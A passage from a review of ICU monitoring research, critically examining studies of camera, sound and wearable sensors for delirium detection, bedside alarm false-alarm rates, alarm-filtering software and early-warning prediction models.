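The model detected cerebral dysfunction with an AUC of 0.90 on new minutes from infants in its training set and 0.76 on infants outside it. For sedation, which the researchers defined by the drugs an infant was receiving, the AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.87.

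The specialist made one EEG diagnosis per calendar day, so a minute held back for testing usually had the same label as neighbouring minutes in the training set. A model could therefore score well by learning how much a particular infant tends to move. For this reason, 0.76 is the relevant figure, although it also comes from the same hospital and cameras.

### Restless delirium and quiet delirium

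In the hyperactive form of delirium, patients fidget, scan the room and pick at bedding or tubes. In the hypoactive form they move little and respond slowly, which staff can easily mistake for rest. *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults*, by Mendu, Tesh and colleagues (2026), says the hypoactive form has the more worrying outlook and that staff often fail to diagnose it.

All four delirious patients in the Florida pilot had the hyperactive form. That probably explains their wrist results, including a median of 359 motionless minutes in the 12-hour night, compared with 602 in the other group. An alarm based on these data would go off for agitated patients, whom nurses have probably noticed already. In the same data, a patient with hypoactive delirium would look like one who was sleeping well.

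*TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later study, suggests the opposite. It analysed about 60,000 camera-hours from 280 patients in eight rooms at Stanford Hospital. A general-purpose AI model that can interpret images reviewed the video minute by minute and recorded which of 15 actions were visible, such as an arm movement or contact with a clinician. The 53 patients who had a positive CAM-ICU at any point in their stay showed less purposeful activity than the 227 who did not.

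The Stanford and Florida findings may both be right. A patient can pull at a sheet all night, which an accelerometer counts as activity, and still do very little on purpose. The mix of patients also matters, since a group with more hypoactive delirium will move less on average. Neither result gives a movement threshold that separates delirious patients from the rest.

The Stanford comparison covers whole stays, so the delirious group's figures include hours or days when those patients were thinking clearly. A difference between groups over a stay doesn't show that the cameras would detect the start of an episode. The action labels are also rough. On 397 clips that people had labelled, the best model was right 84.8% of the time, but always giving the most common answer for each action would have been right 77.7% of the time. The best model found 61% of the actions that were present.

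Mendu and colleagues tried to classify delirium directly from short videos. Their 50 patients were on medical and neurological wards at Massachusetts General Hospital, not in intensive care. The researchers filmed 109 delirium assessments of about three minutes each, 20 of which were positive. Software tracked the patients' eyes, face and limbs and computed 232 measures of posture and movement.

Of those measures, 23 differed between the delirious and non-delirious videos at the 0.05 level. Chance alone would produce about 12, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Combining all 232 worked better, with an AUC of 0.79, a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 78%. The PPV was 42%, so more than half of the positive results were wrong.

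Unlike the Florida team, Mendu and colleagues kept each patient's videos together when they split the data to train and test the classifier. But the software that located the body points had been trained on frames from all 50 patients, and an earlier version did noticeably worse on patients it had not seen.

The task was also easier because an examiner was asking questions in these videos, which gave an awake, attentive patient something to respond to. At three in the morning there is no conversation, and the researchers expect video alone to have trouble telling a sleeping patient from one with hypoactive delirium. They also excluded 40 videos of patients wearing masks. A similar rule in an ICU would exclude the many patients who have an oxygen mask or a breathing tube.

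### Counting the people in the room

Cameras can also count visitors and staff, and three studies have examined whether those counts are related to delirium. In the Florida pilot, delirious patients had fewer people in the room during the day and more at night. The next study from the same university found nearly the opposite.

Siegel, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Computer Vision in the Intensive Care Unit (ICU) for Examining Visitation*, used depth cameras in the rooms of 44 patients. Their person detector had an F1 score of 0.81 on patients who were not in its training data. It did worse on people lying in bed than on people standing, because blankets hide the body's outline. Before daytime assessments that found delirium, the rooms held an average of 2.06 people, including the patient, compared with 1.51 before assessments that did not. At night the averages were 1.48 and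 1.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rooms also held more people on average when patients were unstable (1.68 against 1.52). But the study counted patients as unstable if they needed a ventilator, a kidney machine, drugs to support blood pressure or a large blood transfusion. Each of these treatments brings staff to the bedside, so the result almost follows from the definition.

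The paper suggests that extra people may harm patients by disturbing their sleep, but acknowledges that the data can't establish cause. A patient who gets worse may press the call button or set off an alarm, which then brings extra people. Many recordings again came from the same patients. The manuscript reports no correction for multiple testing, although it still contains a note reminding the authors to mention it.

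At the Mayo Clinic, Nalaie, Herasevich and colleagues (2024) distinguished staff from visitors, which the depth cameras could not do (*Clinician and Visitor Activity Patterns in an Intensive Care Unit Room*). Their model counted anyone not in scrubs as a visitor. In half-hour windows around 154 delirium assessments of 52 patients, clinicians spent an average of 15.6 minutes in the room when the assessment was positive and 13.6 when it was negative. Visitors spent an average of 12.0 and 16.5 minutes, respectively.

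The visitor result has at least two plausible explanations. Company may help keep patients oriented and so protect them from delirium, in which case a low visitor count is a reason to call the family. Alternatively, relatives may leave sooner when the patient doesn't recognise them, which would make the low count a consequence of the delirium.

The differences are also small relative to the error in the measurements. The best version of the software counted clinicians correctly 78% of the time and visitors 79%. Each window was centred on the delirium assessment, so it normally included the person doing the assessment. Siegel and colleagues had left out the 15 minutes before each assessment to avoid this. At Mayo, the camera clocks did not always match the assessment times, and the team kept mismatches of up to 30 minutes, so some windows may have missed the assessment. Nalaie and colleagues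 had too few patients for a formal statistical test and present the figures only as description.

### Noise and light as predictors of delirium

The Florida group has since tested whether a room's sound and light alone could predict delirium. In *Risk Stratification for ICU Delirium using Pervasive Ambient Sensing Information*, Zhang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2026) used up to a week of recordings from 309 patients in nine ICUs at one hospital. They summarised each day and night by its loudest, quietest and typical sound levels and its average light. Neural networks then used these summaries, without information about age, diagnosis or treatment, to predict whether the patient would have delirium during a set period after the recording.

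The researchers trained the networks on 247 patients and tested them on the other 62. The best AUC was 0.80, both for sound alone and for sound and light together, while light alone did worse. An AUC of 0.80 would be remarkable for a sound meter on a wall, and there are good reasons to expect a lower figure in practice.

#### Choosing the best of many results

Zhang and colleagues compared 120 combinations of four network types, three sets of inputs and ten prediction periods. They used separate validation data to choose between models, and the same type of network did best throughout. But the best-scoring prediction period varied with the inputs, from 28 days for sound to five for light and seven for the two together. It is hard to see why a week of noise should predict delirium best over the following four weeks, and chance would produce similar variation.

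Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 62 test patients became delirious and the true AUC was 0.70 for every prediction period. With so few patients, each AUC estimate would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the highest of ten independent estimates would average about 0.81. But the ten results overlap heavily, because they come from the same patients and every 28-day period contains the shorter ones. The inflation would therefore be smaller, though the best figure would still tend to be too high. Choosing one model and one period in advance, then testing them on new patients, would remove this bias.

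#### Cause or marker

Noise could cause delirium by disrupting sleep, or there could simply be more noise around the patients who were already most likely to become delirious. Someone on a ventilator and several infusions has more equipment, alarms and staff in the room than someone waiting for a ward bed. Severe illness would then cause both the noise and the delirium, and the two would be correlated even if the noise did no harm. This confounding also affects the night-time noise data in the pilot.

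In the sound model, daytime levels mattered more than night-time levels. A busy room around a sick patient could explain this at least as well as lost sleep could. But the finding doesn't rule out lost sleep, because Siegel and colleagues cite evidence that ICU patients get about half their sleep during the day.

The 0.80 could also reflect length of stay, because of how the team prepared the data. Recording stopped when a patient left the ICU, and the researchers filled the missing days with zeros to make every record seven days long. A network could therefore use the zeros alone to distinguish a two-day stay from a week-long one, and patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. The light data were padded the same way but gave poorer predictions, so length of stay probably doesn't explain the whole result. A model given only the number of recorded days would show how much of the 0.80 length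 of stay explains.

The listed exclusions also don't include patients who were already delirious during the recorded week. If these patients stayed in the study, the networks were partly recognising delirium that nurses had already found, which is much easier than predicting it.

Quieter rooms should prevent some delirium if noise is a cause of it, but not if noise is only a marker. Even as a marker, noise measured by a sound meter might give useful warning, provided it added something to what staff already know from the chart. Researchers could test this by putting severity, sedation and ventilation into the model first and then checking whether sound improves it. Zhang and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their result leaves open whether the meter adds anything.

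Noise can still be worth reducing. In the pilot, noise levels for both delirious and non-delirious patients were well above the World Health Organization's recommended 35 decibels. Staff can turn down alarms or close doors without a prediction model.

### Other rooms and other hospitals

Developers have tried most of these systems only where they built them. An early example is a collaboration between Stanford and an ICU in Salt Lake City. Yeung, Rinaldo and colleagues (2019, *A computer vision system for deep learning-based detection of patient mobilization activities*) mounted depth sensors in seven rooms to detect patients getting into or out of a bed or chair. Moving early helps patients recover strength, but nurses' notes record it only partly.

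The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 89.2%, averaged over the four activities. It correctly counted the staff helping the patient 68.8% of the time. Most errors occurred when two or three people stood around the patient and blocked the view. The researchers split 563 events at random into training and test sets. They did not record how many patients the events came from, so it is unknown how often the same patient appeared in both sets.

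The specificity is less impressive than it looks because it applies to single frames. If it held all day, the detector for one activity would wrongly flag about 2.6 hours of video per room each day, while the movements it was meant to detect lasted nine seconds on average. The labelled data covered only 5.7 hours of two months of round-the-clock recording, chosen because nurses had flagged a movement at about that time. Quiet footage is probably easier to classify than the minutes around a real transfer, so the amount of wrongly flagged video may be much lower.

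LookDeep Health, which sells video monitoring, has tried its system in far more places. *Continuous patient monitoring with AI*, a 2025 paper by the company's research department, covers 11 hospitals across three states in one healthcare network. The patients were at high risk of falling and were not specifically in intensive care. The cameras were on mobile carts, so the view differed from room to room.

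The latest version of the software detected people with an F1 score of 0.91 in 10,000 test images, while a standard detector without hospital training scored 0.41. This is strong evidence that software for hospital rooms needs to be trained on hospital images, but weaker evidence of how well it would work in a new hospital, because the test images came from the same 11 hospitals as the training images.

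The system is also meant to show when a patient is alone, since falls tend to go unseen then. The company checked this over time in only ten patients, all of whom had fallen, by having people log when each was alone. An earlier version of the software agreed with the logs 82% of the time on average, and 80% at night. For one patient, it greatly overestimated the time alone at night. The public dataset of 387 patients contains the software's output without a human check of this kind.

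Newborn units may be a better place to start because infants stay in one spot, so the camera can too. Yet Gleason, Richter and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate prediction of neurologic changes in critically ill infants using pose AI*, the preprint of the Mount Sinai study, that only 47% of the video showed enough of the body to measure movement. Swaddling hid the infants in much of the rest. After further checks on age and video quality, the team could use data from 63 of the 115 infants to develop its classifiers. All the infants were already having an EEG, usually because doctors suspected a problem, so the results may not apply to infants without a suspected problem. Mount Sinai (2024) announced plans to test the system in other newborn units and to run trials.

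### Who agrees to be filmed, and who benefits

The Mayo Clinic has the most ambitious plan for adults. *Harnessing the Power of Technology to Transform Delirium Severity Measurement* (Raghu, Nalaie and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study of 400 patients aged 50 or over at three sites. Cameras will record continuously, and trained staff will assess delirium four times a day between 5 am and 10 pm. This gives many more reference assessments than the single daily test in the Florida pilot, but none overnight. The aim is to produce a continuous score of delirium severity from video and medical records.

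By March 2025, after more than two years, the team had enrolled 150 of the 665 people it had approached. Discomfort with the camera was the main reason for refusing. People who agreed may differ from those who refused, and 91% of participants were White.

The study also excludes patients with acute brain injury, alcohol withdrawal or a drug overdose, because they can behave much like people with delirium. That makes sense when first training a model to recognize delirium. But these patients are common in ICUs, and a model trained without them will probably raise false alarms when it monitors them.

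Observational studies can show that the equipment keeps working in a busy ICU room and that its recordings vary with the patient's condition. The studies so far have shown both, though the evidence for the first is stronger. To learn whether noise or visitors change the risk of delirium, researchers would have to change them for some patients and not for others. To learn whether the software is accurate at other hospitals, they would have to finalize it and then test it at a hospital that supplied no training data. None of the adult studies has reported such a test.

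Even if detection works, it is far from certain to benefit patients with delirium. Mendu and colleagues point out that good evidence supports measures to prevent delirium, but much less supports treating it once it is obvious. If video detects an episode a few hours sooner, staff may have little more to offer, unless earlier treatment turns out to work better than late treatment.

The Mayo protocol includes a small randomised trial that would begin to test this. In one group, nurses would give the CAM-ICU every 12 hours as usual. In the other, a screen in the room would show the automated score with suggested responses, such as reorienting the patient. The trial would enrol 30 patients, mainly to find out whether staff, patients and families find the score usable and acceptable. It would also record deaths and time on the ventilator, but with about 15 patients in each group, it could detect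 only a very large effect on either.

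## Records from working monitors: false alarms and missed deterioration

Few of the new sensors have raised an alarm in an ICU, but standard bedside monitors have done so for decades. Their alarm records provide more evidence about false alarms than about missed deterioration, because a monitor adds no entry when it fails to sound an alarm.

### A month of alarms in San Francisco

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm and waveform from 77 beds in five adult ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The ethics committee waived consent because the recording did not affect care, so the data cover all 461 patients treated that month, including those too ill to consent to a trial of a wearable.

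The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 1,154,201 were for heart rhythm, 612,927 for a vital sign outside its limits, and 791,632 for a technical problem such as a noisy signal. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then used written rules to judge all 12,671 alarms of six rhythm types. An alarm for asystole (no heartbeat) counted as true if the pressure in an artery fell to near zero at the same moment, or if the patient's record documented a cardiac arrest. It counted as false if heartbeats were visible in any of the seven ECG leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. When two nurses judged the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

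| Alarm | What sets it off | Alarms | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic electrical activity with no proper beats | 158 | 107 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No beat for 5 to 6 seconds | 792 | 260 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row that start in the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 502 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No beat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 272 | 87.7% |
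| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more such beats at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 224 | 94.8% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more such beats at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 40 | 96.7% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 1,405 | 88.8% |

A single patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%. Even if all of them were false, just under 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. The overall false-alarm rate that month was 88.8%, but in another month or hospital, one more or one fewer unusual patient could change the rate by several percentage points.

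Many of the true alarms were of little use. One patient accounted for 334 of the 502 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, and an implanted device ended each of those episodes. Only 12 of the other 168 alarms were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treating an episode that causes no symptoms. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Counting false alarms, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320 was for an episode of that length.

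Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment even when the alarm is correct. Hu (2019), in *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, reports that colleagues found no response in patients' charts to true alarms of this type. The hospital later changed the alarm to a silent text message, which Drew and colleagues expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

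### Why the monitors were wrong

The false alarms came more often from software misreading a good ECG signal than from a poor signal, which loose or dried-out electrodes can cause. Only 9.3% of the false alarms came with a poor signal.

A monitor counts heartbeats by detecting the QRS complex, the tall spike in the ECG at each beat. In the patient with 5,725 alarms, the spikes were small in the six leads that use the limb electrodes, but large enough to detect in the chest lead. In 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms, the software missed beats that were visible in at least one lead.

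Wide QRS complexes also caused false alarms. They are typical of beats that start in the lower chambers, but a pacemaker or a block in the heart's electrical conduction also produces them. The monitors had a mode for patients with pacemakers, but nurses had switched it on for only a third of these patients.

A patient's movement can look like a dangerous heart rhythm on an ECG. In one example, six leads appeared to show ventricular tachycardia while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues suspect that the patient was doing something like brushing their teeth. The bedside screen displayed only two of the leads, and neither was the seventh, so a nurse looking at it would have seen an apparent emergency.

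The annotators could judge 94% of the alarms from all seven ECG leads alone. A wearable adhesive patch with a single ECG channel has no other lead to check, so its software would have to use another signal, such as the pulse or an accelerometer reading that shows the patient is moving.

Some alarms came from settings that did not suit the patient. One patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm the staff already knew about, set off 15,296 alarms for the rhythm and 15,433 for a high heart rate. The patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Over six days, the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour. Raising the limit to 150 would have stopped many of the heart-rate alarms, but the monitor would not have sounded if the rate had climbed to 145 for a new reason.

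### Alarm counts since then

Later studies have mostly counted alarms without checking each one against the signals. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units*, a study from Berlin, found about 123 alarms per bed per day in a surgical and a medical ICU, and 142 and 157 in two units set up for COVID-19. These rates are lower than San Francisco's 187 but don't necessarily show an improvement, because the hospitals used different monitors, settings and counting rules. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, observers in two other ICUs heard 723 alarms in 43 half-hour sessions in 2022 and 2024, or one every 1.8 minutes across the beds they were watching.

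The share of alarms that need no action hasn't clearly fallen. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, reports shares of 72% to 99% in older studies and up to 94% in recent evidence reviews.

Newer equipment can be more accurate and still give nurses more alarms to answer. *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* compared a wireless patch with standard monitoring in 2025. The patch raised 365 high-priority alarms, of which one was false, while the standard system raised 20, of which eight were false. But 361 of the patch's 364 true alarms were for a very fast but otherwise normal heartbeat, probably in a small number of patients. Across all priorities, the patch raised 2,244 alarms, nearly four times the standard system's 601. About the same number were false (195 against 190), so the patch's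 PPV was much higher.

Hospitals also buy software that manages the alarms of existing monitors. Wellstar, the first US health system to use CalmWave's product, announced that bedside alarms in a cardiac ICU fell from 1,635 to 873 a day (*CalmWave's pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms*). A lower count is welcome, but it is weak evidence of safety by itself, since turning the monitors off would bring the count to zero. The number of patients who deteriorated without an alarm before and after the software was introduced would be much more informative.

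### How rare events produce false alarms

PPV falls as events become rarer, and a true event is very rare in any single minute. In a 20-bed unit where patients have four true events a day, software that decides once a minute for each bed whether to sound an alarm makes 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 decisions a day. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 99.5%, which is better than the movement and delirium detectors tested so far.

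- True alarms: 95% of 4 = 3.8 a day
- False alarms: 0.5% of the other 28,796 decisions = 144 a day
- PPV: 3.8 ÷ 147.8 = 2.6%

Staff would answer 38 false alarms for every true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the software could raise at most 3.8 false alarms a day, equivalent to 0.013% of the event-free minutes. That would require a specificity of about 99.987%.

A developer who reports a specificity of 99.5% per minute therefore tells us little about what a nurse will experience. Alarms per bed per day is a more useful figure, and some recent papers on prediction models report it, including *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*.

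#### Waiting before sounding

This calculation counts every wrongly flagged minute as a new alarm, but errors in consecutive minutes are not independent. An electrode that is loose at 10:01 is usually still loose at 10:02, so wrongly flagged minutes come in runs, and a run may trigger only one alarm.

A persistence rule can reduce false alarms by requiring the software to flag several minutes in a row before it sounds. If the errors were independent, a three-minute rule would leave about one false alarm every nine months, but real errors last longer than independent ones would. If each falsely flagged minute has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the 144 false minutes form about 29 runs a day, many of which outlast a short delay.

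| Flagged minutes needed | False alarms a day | PPV | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 12% | None |
| 3 | 18.4 | 17% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 11.8 | 24% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 3.9 | 50% | 9 minutes |

The table assumes that the software still catches 3.8 events a day and flags every minute of each one. If it had an independent 95% chance of flagging each minute, it would flag all of the first ten only 60% of the time, and the other alarms would come even later or never. A nine-minute wait may be acceptable for a slow rise in breathing rate, but it is disastrous in a cardiac arrest.

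Shorter delays can work well for signals that often cross the alarm limit only briefly. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have removed almost all of those short alarms, though some were surely real, brief falls in oxygen. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites studies in which delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67%.

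In the San Francisco data, requiring ventricular tachycardia to last ten seconds before an alarm sounded would have removed 85% of the true alarms for it, leaving the ones that the hospital's specialists wanted to know about. Requiring 30 seconds would have left only the 12 life-threatening episodes and dangerously delayed the alarm for each. Drew and colleagues consider that too extreme, and point out that most studies of alarm delays had not measured patient outcomes.

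### How deterioration goes unnoticed

False alarms waste nurses' time, but most ways of reducing them also make it easier to miss a deterioration that could kill a patient. Hospitals therefore can't treat the two problems separately.

Staff may silence an alarm or widen its limits to reduce noise, then forget to restore the settings. The signal may also fail. On the San Francisco monitors, prolonged interference stopped the software from checking for any abnormal rhythm, including lethal ones. A foghorn-like tone announced this, but staff had to hear it over all the other sounds. An alarm may also sound without anyone hearing it because the door is closed or the nurse is in another room.

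The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes a 60-year-old man who died after a head injury in 2010. His heart rate rose and his oxygen level fell, and both set off alarms in the ICU. Staff responded an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. Each report could list several contributing factors.

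| Contributing factor | Events |
|---|---|
| Someone had wrongly turned the alarm off | 36 |
| The alarm system was absent or inadequate | 30 |
| Staff could not hear the alarm everywhere | 25 |
| The settings were wrong | 21 |

The alert also names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, without giving a number. That ranking isn't surprising, because people who have heard hundreds of pointless alarms have good reason to turn one off.

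#### Why the deaths give no rate

The FDA's database of device reports contained 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, or about 103 a year. Bedside monitors accounted for more of them than any other type of device, according to *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*. The Joint Commission's reports, which cover a partly overlapping period, contained about 23 alarm-related deaths a year. Both figures count reported deaths, so neither is an estimate of how many patients died this way.

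These databases can't be used to calculate a rate of alarm-related deaths because they have neither a complete count of the deaths nor a count of the patients at risk. A death is counted only if someone notices that an alarm played a part, which is easy to overlook when a very sick patient dies, and the hospital reports it. Most reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary. Nobody records how many hours of monitoring passed without harm.

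Reports also over-represent the worst outcomes. In Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025), 60% of the reported delays in treatment ended in death, but hospitals have little reason to report a delay that caused no harm. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Becker's Hospital Review lists 22 reported failures of alarm response for 2021, compared with an average of 28 alarm-related events a year in the earlier period. Alarms may have become safer, hospitals may have reported less, or the categories may have changed. The FDA warns on its *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* page that the database's reports alone cannot establish a rate, a trend or a comparison between devices.

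The reports are still good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen. A hospital can use them to list hazards, but not to estimate how likely each one is.

#### What false alarms do to attention

False alarms wake patients, frighten families and lead to alarm fatigue. Fernandes and colleagues cite a finding that nurses match their response rate to how reliable they think the alarms are, so nurses who believe 10% of alarms are true respond to about 10%.

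If that were exactly right, a system's sensitivity would be a poor measure of how well it protects patients. A system that detects 95% of events but gets a response to one alarm in ten would bring a nurse to 9.5% of events, while one that detects 80% and gets a response to nine alarms in ten would bring a nurse to 72%.

Real staff discriminate between alarms more than this. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months, about 85% of them technical. Staff confirmed the most urgent clinical alarms after a median of 11 seconds and the less urgent ones after 132 seconds. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to the urgent alarms by one second, but only about five to slow the response to the less urgent ones by the same amount. Extra alarms therefore caused much more delay in responding to milder warnings,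 where most early signs of deterioration would appear. Confirming an alarm may only mean pressing a button, so these times don't show how quickly anyone examined the patient.

Under its *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, the Joint Commission still requires each hospital to identify its most important alarms and specify who may change their limits or switch them off.

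### Filtering alarms with a second signal

Software can check an alarm against another measurement before it sounds. If the ECG suddenly looks like ventricular tachycardia but the arterial pressure keeps pulsing as before, the ECG is probably wrong. But some patients keep a pulse during real ventricular tachycardia, particularly when it is slow, so the check can also discard a true alarm.

*Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019) describes an early false-alarm filter by Aboukhalil and colleagues that used arterial pressure. The filter removed 59.7% of false alarms. It suppressed no true alarms for most rhythms, but it did suppress 9.4% of true alarms for ventricular tachycardia.

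Au-Yeung and colleagues combined the ECG with the optical pulse signal and arterial pressure, where available, and added measures of how clean each signal was. They tested their software on 500 alarms from patients who were not in the training data.

| Alarm | False alarms removed | True alarms lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole | 93% | 6% |
| Very slow heart rate | 62% | 3% |
| Very fast heart rate | 100% | 0% |
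| Ventricular fibrillation | 92% | 0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 86% | 12% |
| All | 85% | 5% |

The result for slow heart rates is too favourable, because the researchers changed the method after the software lost 26% of those true alarms on the first attempt, then tested it again on the same patients. The perfect score for ventricular fibrillation is also weak evidence, since the dataset of 1,250 alarms contained only six true alarms for that rhythm.

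The scoring formula, from a public competition, counted suppressing one true alarm as equal to leaving five false alarms in place. Au-Yeung and colleagues tuned their software to that score and acknowledge that they had not worked out the real consequences of either error. Suppressing 5% of true alarms might score well but be unacceptable to a hospital if those alarms were for patients in cardiac arrest.

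#### Putting a limit on the harm

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes software that can keep an alarm, suppress it or leave it for a person to review. Syed and Yasaei set a maximum for the share of suppressed alarms that are real, then use a statistical test to find settings that should keep the share below that maximum with 95% confidence.

One study used a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals, 71% of them false, to evaluate software that suppresses false alarms. When the software was allowed to suppress at most 5% of true alarms, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms in the test set and 1.5% of the true ones. Raising the limit to 10% increased those figures to 87.4% and almost 9%.

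If a filter performed as well on the San Francisco alarms as it did at the stricter setting, the 3,352 false ventricular tachycardia alarms in that month would fall to about 845, and the PPV would rise from 13% to 37%. The filter would also silence about eight of the 502 true alarms. If it silenced the 12 life-threatening ones at the same rate, it would lose about two of these a year, although longer episodes are probably easier to recognise. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many emergencies staff currently miss because of false alarms, which alarm records don't show.

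The 1.5% is also uncertain. It amounts to about two of the 137 true alarms in the test set, and the true loss could plausibly be around 5%. The guarantee assumes that alarms are independent, but the collection averages more than two per recording. The collection also has no patient identifiers, so the same person may appear in both the training and the test data. When Syed and Yasaei chose the settings on one set of alarms and checked them on another, only one of 15 runs across the wider dataset met the 5% limit. They attribute most such failures to too little data rather than to a poor model.

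A change of electrode or monitor could also introduce new kinds of interference. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) notes that earlier methods of reducing false alarms remain vulnerable to unfamiliar patterns.

A filter that works only on alarms the monitor has already raised can't find events the monitor missed. It can improve the positive predictive value, but the sensitivity of the whole system can only stay the same or fall.

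### Counting the misses

Researchers can find missed deterioration only by starting with the patients who deteriorated and looking back for a warning. Drew and colleagues did this briefly and found that all 17 patients who had a cardiac or respiratory arrest had set off several alarms beforehand. They were therefore confident that the monitors had missed no lethal event.

Even with warnings before all 17 arrests, the true share of arrests without a warning could still be as high as 16%. At one audible alarm every eight minutes, almost any hour in an ICU also contains several alarms, so an alarm before an arrest is useful only if it can be distinguished from those on an ordinary day.

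Weller, Mault and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, looked at both kinds of day for a wearable, the BioButton, though on general wards. The coin-sized device is worn on the upper chest and measures heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature and activity. Two US hospitals used it for 11,977 patient stays over 15 months. Several of the researchers work for BioIntelliSense, which makes the device.

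The system produced 0.97 alerts per patient per day at the first hospital and 0.65 at the second, a tiny fraction of what ICU monitors produce. The rate is low mostly because the alerts for high and low values use the median of the past hour's readings, which can't cross a limit until about half of the readings have. A collapse that takes ten minutes would not trigger them. This delay may be reasonable on a ward, where staff take observations hours apart, but not in an ICU.

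The researchers counted a deterioration when a patient needed an emergency team, moved to intensive care or died, but excluded cases such as planned transfers. At least one alert came in the 24 hours before 73% of the 124 deteriorations at the first hospital and 66% of the 71 at the second. Half of the first alerts came more than 16 hours before the deterioration.

But alerts also occurred on 34% of the days without a deterioration at the first hospital and 28% at the second, so some of the alerts before a deterioration must have been coincidence. Of the first hospital's 16,318 patient-days without a deterioration, about 5,500 had an alert, or about 61 for each deterioration that an alert preceded. At the second hospital, the ratio was about 98 to one. Counted this way, the PPV was between 1% and 2%.

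This method can overstate false alarms because it counts an alert as false even when the alert led to treatment that prevented a deterioration. Staff at the first hospital recorded 114 stays in which an alert led to a new diagnosis or a changed order, including cases of sepsis and atrial fibrillation. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown how many of these the nurses would have found anyway. In the first ward to use the device, the average stay fell from 3.07 to 2.75 days over a year, but without a comparison group this can't be attributed to the device either.

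In most of the missed cases, the patient had low oxygen or low blood pressure, which the device does not measure, and resting heart and breathing rates had stayed near normal. A better algorithm using the same signals would probably have missed these cases too.

Another weakness was that, to save money, a nurse at a central station reviewed the alerts and contacted the ward only from 8 am to 5 pm on weekdays. That covers 45 of the 168 hours in a week. An alert at 2 am on a Saturday counted as an early warning in the results, even if nobody looked at it until Monday.

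## Prediction studies on recorded data

A prediction model is meant to warn staff before a measurement crosses the limit that sets off a bedside alarm. It uses the patient's data so far to estimate the risk of deterioration over the next few hours or days. Researchers can build and test such a model on stored records, which puts no patient at risk and covers far more patients than most trials could enrol. But the staff who treated those patients never saw the model's warnings, so the results can't show how anyone would have responded to them.

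### Building a model in Bern

A team in Switzerland (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2020) built one such model for circulatory failure, in which the blood no longer delivers enough oxygen to the organs. *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* used records from Bern University Hospital. The team's preprint, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019), describes the method in detail and uses 36,098 admissions between 2008 and 2016.

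1. Define the event. A patient was in circulatory failure if the blood contained at least 2 mmol/L of lactate, an acid that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, and if the mean arterial pressure was 65 mmHg or lower or the patient was receiving drugs to support the circulation.
2. Choose how far ahead to look. The team chose eight hours.
3. Label the records. Software divided each stay into five-minute steps. It labelled a step positive if the patient was not in failure but would be within eight hours. Of 15 million labelled steps, 3.1% were positive.
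4. Train the model. It combines many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the data. The 500 inputs summarise 112 variables, for example as the lowest blood pressure in the past hour.
5. Test it on patients whom the team had kept out of training.

The model produces a new score every five minutes, so a patient who stays at high risk could set off an alarm each time. To avoid this, the software does not sound another alarm for half an hour after each one. The researchers counted an event as predicted if at least one alarm came between eight hours and five minutes before it.

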